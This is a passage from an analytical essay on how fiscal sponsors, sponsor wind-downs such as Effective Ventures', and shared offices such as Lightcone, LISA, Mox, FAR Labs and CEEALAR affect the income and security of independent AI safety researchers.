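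A US researcher might expect to recover some of the fee by becoming an employee, since the employer then pays half of the Social Security and Medicare taxes. But the sponsor has to find that half somewhere, and normally the only money available is the grant. The sums for one year, before income tax and assuming that the researcher has no other expenses, are roughly:

| | Grant paid directly | Sponsor charging 5% | Sponsor charging 10% |
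|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | None | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare, both halves | $11,300 | $10,800 | $10,200 |
| Left for the researcher | $68,700 | $65,200 | $61,800 |

Sponsorship therefore costs this researcher about $3,500 to $6,900. Health insurance would reduce all three final figures. A sponsor may be able to get a better plan than one person could buy, but it will probably charge the project for the plan too.

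The time saved is unlikely to justify the sponsor's fee by itself. At $80,000 a year, an hour of the researcher's work costs about $40, so the sponsor would have to save them 100 to 200 hours to cover the fee. Someone with one grant and few expenses probably doesn't spend that long on accounts and tax, and could also pay an accountant.

Clients' accounts are much more enthusiastic. Epoch's director credits Rethink Priorities with saving hundreds of hours of work, and the head of Consultants for Impact attributes nearly 90 per cent of its impact over a year to being able to concentrate on its main work and expand the team. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the director of Timaeus, a research group, praises Ashgro's responsiveness and knowledge. But the sponsors chose these quotations, and the people quoted ran organisations or teams. Epoch's savings came partly from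 help with hiring, which a lone researcher doesn't need. Former clients who found their sponsor slow or expensive have no similar place to say so, and may want to stay on good terms with it.

Sponsorship is easier to justify when a funder will pay only a 501(c)(3) charity, because the researcher's choice is then between $72,000 and nothing. Foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charity) often have this rule. A US researcher can set up a charity instead, but approval can take months even with the short application form. That form is only for charities that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year, so an $80,000 grant would be too large.

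The largest grants to individuals show what this access can be worth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the money that its evaluators recommended Jaan Tallinn give away that year. Three of the entries are simply people's names, and in each case the money was to go to a charity:

- $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, through Lightcone Infrastructure;
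- $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, also through Lightcone;
- $202,000 for research led by James Payor, through the Good Forever Foundation.

Wentworth's grant is about three times the total of his two 2021 LTFF grants, although it may have to pay for other people or last more than a year. Tallinn's money goes to a few companies as well as charities, but no individual on the list was due to receive a grant personally.

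A sponsor can also make a grant easier for a fund that does pay individuals. Grants to individuals had caused the LTFF legal difficulty, and in 2025 EA Funds prioritized registered charities. An applicant with a sponsor might have avoided some of the delay, though the fund would still have had to find the research worth funding.

### What stays insecure

A researcher on a sponsor's payroll has an employer, but the job usually lasts only as long as the grant. The sponsor has no duty to find more money and rarely has any to spare. JJ Hepburn's acquaintance, who worked for a year on a grant and was then refused a second, would have lost their income at least as soon with a sponsor. If a researcher draws the same amount each month, a sponsor's 10 per cent fee shortens a twelve-month grant by about five weeks.

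Sponsorship can make a refusal less damaging by giving the researcher somewhere else to apply. Suppose the usual funder has a 50 per cent chance of renewing a grant, and a sponsor lets the researcher also apply to a foundation with a 30 per cent chance of saying yes. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65 per cent. The gain would be smaller if both funders asked the same people for references, or in a year like 2023, when several funders were short of money at once.

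Researchers employed by a US sponsor can often claim unemployment insurance after their grant runs out. Sick pay depends on the sponsor's policies and comes out of the grant.

A few sponsors can help with immigration, which was the main difficulty for the Canadian researcher who wanted to move to the US or UK. Rethink Priorities reports 32 successful applications for US and UK work visas, and can employ people in many other countries through local companies that handle their contracts. It doesn't guarantee a visa, and the researcher would have to get one of its few places and pay a higher fee. They might also have to leave the country if nobody renewed the grant.

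A sponsor also can't always protect a researcher from a funder that pays late. An advertisement for a job at Ashgro lists examples of its past work, including finding out why the money from a set of grants wasn't arriving, then working with a project's staff to solve the cash-flow problem that the grants' conditions had caused. An experienced administrator is probably better at this than a researcher. But the need to involve the project's staff suggests that Ashgro couldn't just pay everyone while it waited for the money.

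### When a sponsor winds down

Sponsorship also adds a risk. When a foundation pays a self-employed researcher directly, the money goes into the researcher's bank account. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the money belongs to the charity, so the charity's other projects, debts and legal problems can affect it.

For years, several of effective altruism's best-known organisations, including EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours, were legally part of Effective Ventures. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures paid $26.8 million to settle claims by the bankruptcy estate. It decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, and its chief executive said in *EV updates* that he didn't expect it to go on sponsoring several projects, if it survived at all.

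EA Funds was in a weak position to leave Effective Ventures. It made grants in many countries and handled at least ten million a year, but had two full-time employees. In April 2025, the leaders of EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote in CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds had depended on Effective Ventures more than the other projects had. They decided that the two projects would leave together as one organisation, aiming for July 1, 2025.

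Because of the move, EA Funds stopped processing new grants in June and July, and said that any request sent after May 9 would wait until at least August 1. Someone who applied on May 10 had to wait nearly 12 weeks before the process could finish, compared with the LTFF's mean response time of 54 days. A researcher living on $80,000 a year would lose about $13,300 in two months without pay, well above Ashgro's highest fee. These researchers were exposed to Effective Ventures' problems because their funder had chosen it as a sponsor, though they hadn't chosen it themselves.

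An earlier restriction is harder to explain. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) application page in early 2025, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which were part of the same organisation, could not make grants that ended after August 31, 2025. One applicant remembered seeing the notice around December. The LTFF expected to pay most of that round's grants by the end of April, so a researcher who couldn't start until then would have had at most four months of funding.

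When people asked about the rule on February 5 and 10 under the LTFF's call for applications, the fund replied that it had just managed to lift the limit for its own grants. Grantees could keep any money left over at the end of August if their project was still running. The form still showed the old date for a while, which may have led some applicants to ask for less time than they needed.

The winding down of Effective Ventures may have caused the restriction, but when someone asked the LTFF about the cause, nobody answered. The timing makes this plausible, because EA Funds was due to leave Effective Ventures two months before the August date, and a charity that may soon close has good reason not to sign agreements it can't supervise to the end. The limit also covered two funds with the same legal host.

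However, the LTFF dropped the limit months before the planned move, while the Infrastructure Fund apparently kept it. If the host's closure had made later end dates impossible, both funds should have had to keep the limit. Perhaps the LTFF found a way around the problem first, or perhaps the limit had another cause, such as how EA Funds paid its running costs. The limit's connection with Effective Ventures is likely but unconfirmed, whereas EA Funds gave the move as the reason for the summer pause.

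Effective Ventures still existed after August. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the Centre was still part of Effective Ventures and that leaving had taken longer than planned. So a sponsor can spend years winding down, and long before it closes, its projects may have trouble planning.

General sponsors can close too. The Open Collective Foundation let groups raise and spend money through its website, and told them on its page *Get your initiative up and running today* that they wouldn't need a bank account or legal entity. Early in 2024 it announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year. Its groups had to spend their money or find another sponsor to take it, because a group with no legal existence of its own can't simply withdraw the balance.

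A researcher can limit this risk before signing. Northeastern University School of Law recommends a written agreement on how the project can leave and what happens to its assets. Payment in instalments would leave less money with the sponsor at any time, but the researcher would then depend on the funder to keep paying. A researcher can also use two charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, split equally between MIRI and Ashgro. The list gives no reason for the split, but trouble at one charity would put only half of the money at risk. For a single $40,000 stipend, a second sponsor would probably not be worth the extra work.

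## What shared offices change

A fiscal sponsor can handle a researcher's accounts, but someone who works alone still has nobody nearby to ask about a strange result. Several AI safety groups run shared offices partly for this reason. Members get a desk, meeting rooms and often meals, and they work near other people in the field. When LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, announced its office, it gave examples of help that ordinary offices lack, such as setting up a piece of software or spending ten minutes criticising a new idea about interpretability.

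Sharing an office could help researchers when a grant runs out. A colleague who has read someone's drafts for six months can write a specific reference, and alignment funders rely heavily on references from people they trust. Members may also hear about jobs early.

A shared office sometimes puts researchers in the same building as a funder. Oliver Habryka ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, while helping to decide LTFF grants. Austin Chen works on both Manifund and Mox, an office in San Francisco. Ryan Kidd co-founded LISA, co-directs MATS and has made grants as a Manifund regrantor.

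### The Lightcone Offices

Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, opened its offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes, and closed them in March 2023. Habryka and Ben Pace (2023) estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests and people who came only for parties. Three organisations had their main office there, and individual researchers worked alongside them.

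Each month the offices cost about $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Lightcone's staff time added about $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month, so the total was roughly $116,000 a month, enough to fund three average LTFF grants.

The cost per person depends on who counts as a user. Dividing by everyone who ever visited would greatly understate it. Lightcone later said that 100 or more people had more or less permanent access, so the offices cost at most about $1,160 a month per person, or $14,000 a year. If only 60 of them came in a typical week, the cost was about $1,900 a month per weekly user. Guests, who did not have keycards, probably raised the number of visitors by 30 to 50 per cent and so lowered the cost per visit.

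Lightcone started its office in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, because it wanted to open within three weeks and be free to leave at short notice. Habryka and Pace thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. At a normal rent, the cost per member would have been about $930 a month.

### Why Lightcone closed them

The offices closed mainly because Habryka had come to doubt that the community they served was doing good, rather than because of money. A shared office speeds up whatever its members are working on, so it is worth having only if most of that work is worth speeding up. He suspected that some alignment research had helped companies turn AI into products, and that alignment ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. FTX's collapse strengthened these doubts.

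Pace's reasons had more to do with how offices work. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there to notice problems, and he found it hard to experiment once he had promised people a desk. He thought members had done little to help one another develop, with exceptions such as exercises John Wentworth ran. He had also seen few new projects come from collaborations, except between people who already had a long history together.

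Lightcone's admission policy also worked against some of the people who most needed a desk, including independent researchers who might have hoped it would help them win a grant. Habryka and Pace admitted people whose work the team respected, but also people in good standing in the field, for example because they already had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Habryka had also felt strong social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, and he thought that giving in to it was probably a terrible mistake.

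Working near funders has drawbacks. One member told Pace that they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to find out what the field rewarded. Commenters on the announcement discussed why some people think more clearly outside Berkeley, and blamed a strong but ambiguous status hierarchy and pressure to hold certain views, which had got worse as money became scarce. Researchers who work alone on an unusual idea may do better at some distance from these pressures, even if they miss a few useful introductions.

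### What members did next

Lightcone gave about eight weeks' notice of the closure, nearly twice what a postdoc at the University of California gets. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 individuals about how it would affect them. He also offered to put anyone who wanted to stay in the building in touch with WeWork, which charged $1,000 to $6,000 a month for a room.

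The organisations seem to have recovered quickly. One commenter understood that they had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same donors who supported Lightcone. One of the three, FAR (now FAR.AI), opened FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley that March. According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, it had around 30 members about six months later, mostly from four organisations. FAR Labs planned to add one to three more organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members.

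It is less clear where the individuals went. Some probably joined FAR Labs, and others may have gone back to working at home. Lightcone's next venue, Lighthaven, mostly hosts events and had few places for them. In early 2025 it had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff. Lighthaven charges for most things, and the team thinks this has made people act less oddly and less sycophantically towards them.

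### Prices and places in 2026

Independent researchers can still apply to several offices. FAR.AI's *Programs* describes the current terms of FAR.Labs, and LISA's *Membership overview* lists its membership types as of late 2025. Mox publishes a price for each desk. CEEALAR, in Blackpool, England, is both a residence and a workplace.

| | Price | Admission | Places for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
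| LISA, London | Has charged residents different rates according to their circumstances | By application; has mostly wanted a research record or a convincing reference | Visiting membership, meant for people who mainly work elsewhere |
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Free for up to four weeks, then enough to cover its costs | By application, for work on trustworthy and secure AI | Yes, though it has given organisations priority |
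| Mox, San Francisco | $800 a month for a dedicated desk | Looks for people working on AI safety and other important problems | Yes, month to month with 30 days' notice |
| CEEALAR, Blackpool | £0 to £900 a month, including a room and vegan food | Needs a clear project, but no credentials | 15 to 20 residents, for up to 12 months |

LISA has become less suitable for someone who wants a permanent base. In 2024 it listed a resident membership for individuals. By the end of 2025 the only individual membership was for visitors, who could use the communal areas and book a desk. Organisations could reserve fixed desks for their staff, and programmes such as MATS could bring their participants. LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion.

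A desk at Mox costs $4,800 for six months, or 12 per cent of a $40,000 grant. Researchers who can't afford one may be able to visit free twice a month through the Mox guest programme, but this is mostly for people affiliated with one of its partner organisations, and independent researchers may not be. People who work on AI safety and are visiting from other cities can also ask for access.

CEEALAR charges at most about $1,200 a month, including housing, which is only $400 more than a desk at Mox. Its call for applicants, *Applications open*, gives a mathematics graduate pursuing an independent alignment project as one example of a suitable resident. CEEALAR usually decides within two weeks, although it may hold an application until eight weeks before the applicant wants to arrive. The first stay lasts up to six weeks, and residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a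 time. Some also get a stipend if they need one and CEEALAR considers their project important enough.

### What members report

The most detailed account comes from Hoagy Cunningham, first author on the independent paper on sparse autoencoders. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, he describes the spring of 2023, when he was living on his first LTFF grant and working in the British Library. He got through his daily work but hardly spoke to anyone, and found it easy to spend weeks without making progress.

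Around April, Cunningham began using a London office that MATS had set up for its participants and that later became LISA. Conversations there got him thinking about the problem that sparse autoencoders address. He emailed his thoughts to another researcher, who referred him to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had already made progress on the same idea but had no time to continue, so Cunningham took it over. Sharkey became his mentor at MATS, they produced the paper that summer, and Anthropic then offered Cunningham a job.

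Cunningham thought he might have had a 50 per cent chance of getting into MATS without the office, and would probably have needed about six more months of independent research before getting a job offer. If he was right, the office saved him from having to find another grant in a year when the LTFF was short of money. But the introduction to Sharkey came from an email he could have sent from the library, if he had had the same idea there.

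Sohaib Imran, working remotely from Lancaster University, estimated that LISA had raised his productivity by nearly 50 per cent. A MATS participant who spent a summer at the Lightcone Offices thought they had learned alignment research more than three times as fast as before. Callum McDougall prepared for his Anthropic interviews with Cunningham at LISA, and was confident that he would not have got his offer otherwise. An anonymous MATS participant also found LISA productive, but complained that its high fees deterred many people.

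These reports come from four people at LISA and one at Lightcone, and LISA had reason to publish favourable ones. McDougall also sat on LISA's advisory board. Mox surveyed its members in August 2025, but Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF* quotes only three replies, all enthusiastic, and doesn't give the number of respondents or the questions. None of the three mentions grants or income. CEEALAR requires every guest to complete a survey at the end of their stay, so the responses should include some from people who didn't enjoy it.

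### Telling the office's effect from its choice of members

Offices admit people who were already likely to do well, so their members' success shows little about the office's effect. LASR Labs, a research programme that works from LISA, reports that 90 per cent of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. But LASR selected them from its applicants and gave them supervisors and a paper to write. Most of them might have found the same jobs working in a different building.

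An example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 200 researchers apply to an office with 100 desks. Half of them have an 80 per cent chance of finding a grant or job within a year, and the other half have a 40 per cent chance. If the office picks all the stronger applicants and has no effect on their chances, about 80 of its members will succeed, compared with about 40 of the people it turned away, and it could truthfully report that its members succeeded twice as often.

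A lottery would be the best way to avoid this. An office with more good applicants than desks could apply its usual standard, choose at random among everyone who met it, and follow both groups' income and work for a year or two. If having a desk raised the share who found a grant or job from 50 to 70 per cent, the study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take nearly 400 in each. LISA planned for 120 researchers in total, so several offices would probably have to combine their applicants over a few years.

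Lightcone's closure is limited evidence of how shared offices affect researchers. It took desks away from strong and weak researchers alike, but it came four months after FTX's collapse, which had made grants harder to get. Either the closure or the difficulty of getting grants could have caused a fall in members' success that spring.

A lottery could also make a transfer look like an improvement. If a fund can afford only 13 grants a month, an office that gets its members better references may just move grants from people without a desk to people with one. Members would become more secure, but independent researchers as a whole would not. To produce a net gain, the office would have to improve the research, attract new money or help people into jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

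### What an office does to a researcher's savings

An ordinary office provides no income and usually costs its members money. Suppose a researcher whose grant has ended has $6,000 left and spends $2,500 a month. The money would last about 10 weeks, or less than eight if they also paid $800 a month for a desk. If they stayed at CEEALAR at its highest price and spent $300 a month on everything else, it would last four months, provided they had no rent to pay elsewhere. With a free place, it would last longer than CEEALAR's 12-month limit.

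CEEALAR reduces precarity most directly, but only for people who can move to Blackpool. Someone with children or a lease will probably find that difficult. Most foreign residents come without a visa or on a visitor visa, which normally limits them to six months in Britain.

A desk can still pay for itself if it makes the next grant more likely. For someone hoping for another $40,000, spending $4,800 on six months at Mox breaks even if it raises the chance of renewal by 12 percentage points, ignoring what they would earn if refused. An increase that large seems possible for a newcomer unknown to funders. It is less likely for someone like Wentworth, whose work the LTFF's managers already admired, though he might want a desk to be around other people.

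LISA's founders recognised that researchers also need an income. Their most ambitious budget, of $3.74 million a year, included ten research fellowships costing about $100,000 each. The fellows would have met LISA's research director every two weeks and reported on their progress every three months. The basic version of the office, with staff and a desk for each researcher, would have cost about $10,000 a person. Paying a researcher's salary costs about ten times as much as providing office space, which probably helps explain why shared offices are easier to find than fellowships of this kind.

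Location excludes many more people. Richard Möhn lived in Japan. The Manifund applicant who lived in Buenos Aires on $1,500 a month would have had to spend more than half of that on a desk at Mox, before paying San Francisco rent. Kairos, which supports people entering AI safety, has considered opening an office near Boston, but it had not committed to a lease when it asked for expressions of interest.

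Mox has planned a fellowship that would bring independent researchers to the US on J-1 exchange visas. Mox says it meets official requirements for cultural exchange that many other organisations can't. The Canadian researcher who spent years looking for a visa wanted something close to this, although a J-1 is temporary and the researcher would still need money to live on.

### Losing the grant and the desk together

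Offices often depend on the same donors as their members. LISA opened in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for its first six months. Open Philanthropy was also matching donations to the LTFF during almost the same period, so a researcher with an LTFF grant and a desk at LISA that autumn relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for both. Lightcone and the LTFF were short of money at the same time. In June 2023, Habryka blamed Lightcone's shortage on FTX's collapse in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* and asked for $3 million to $6 million for the following year.

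The overlap between grant and office funding matters because a desk is most useful to someone who has just lost a grant and needs introductions. Suppose a researcher has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing their grant and a 20 per cent chance of losing their office. If the two are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4 per cent. If both depend entirely on whether one donor continues to give, it is 20 per cent. The real figure for most members is presumably in between.

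FAR Labs relied less on donors in 2023, since members' fees paid for its daily running costs and grants paid only for programmes, workshops and outside visitors. But independent members usually pay their fees out of grants. If grants became scarce, some of these members would have to leave, and the office would either raise its prices or fill their desks with employees of organisations.

Mox gets money from a wider range of people. In early 2026 it had 183 members, 50 to 80 of whom came in on a typical day. It spent about $130,000 a month, or $710 per member, earned about $100,000 a month, and had only a few months of reserves. It had raised $450,000 by mid-March and expected to cover its own costs by the end of the year through memberships, private offices, events and programmes it hosts for others.

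Some of Mox's rent comes from technology start-ups, which would probably keep paying if AI safety donors cut back. But Chen said that finding such tenants takes a lot of staff time. He gave this as one reason Mox had not organised obvious things like social evenings for AI safety people, where a member whose grant was about to end might have met an employer.
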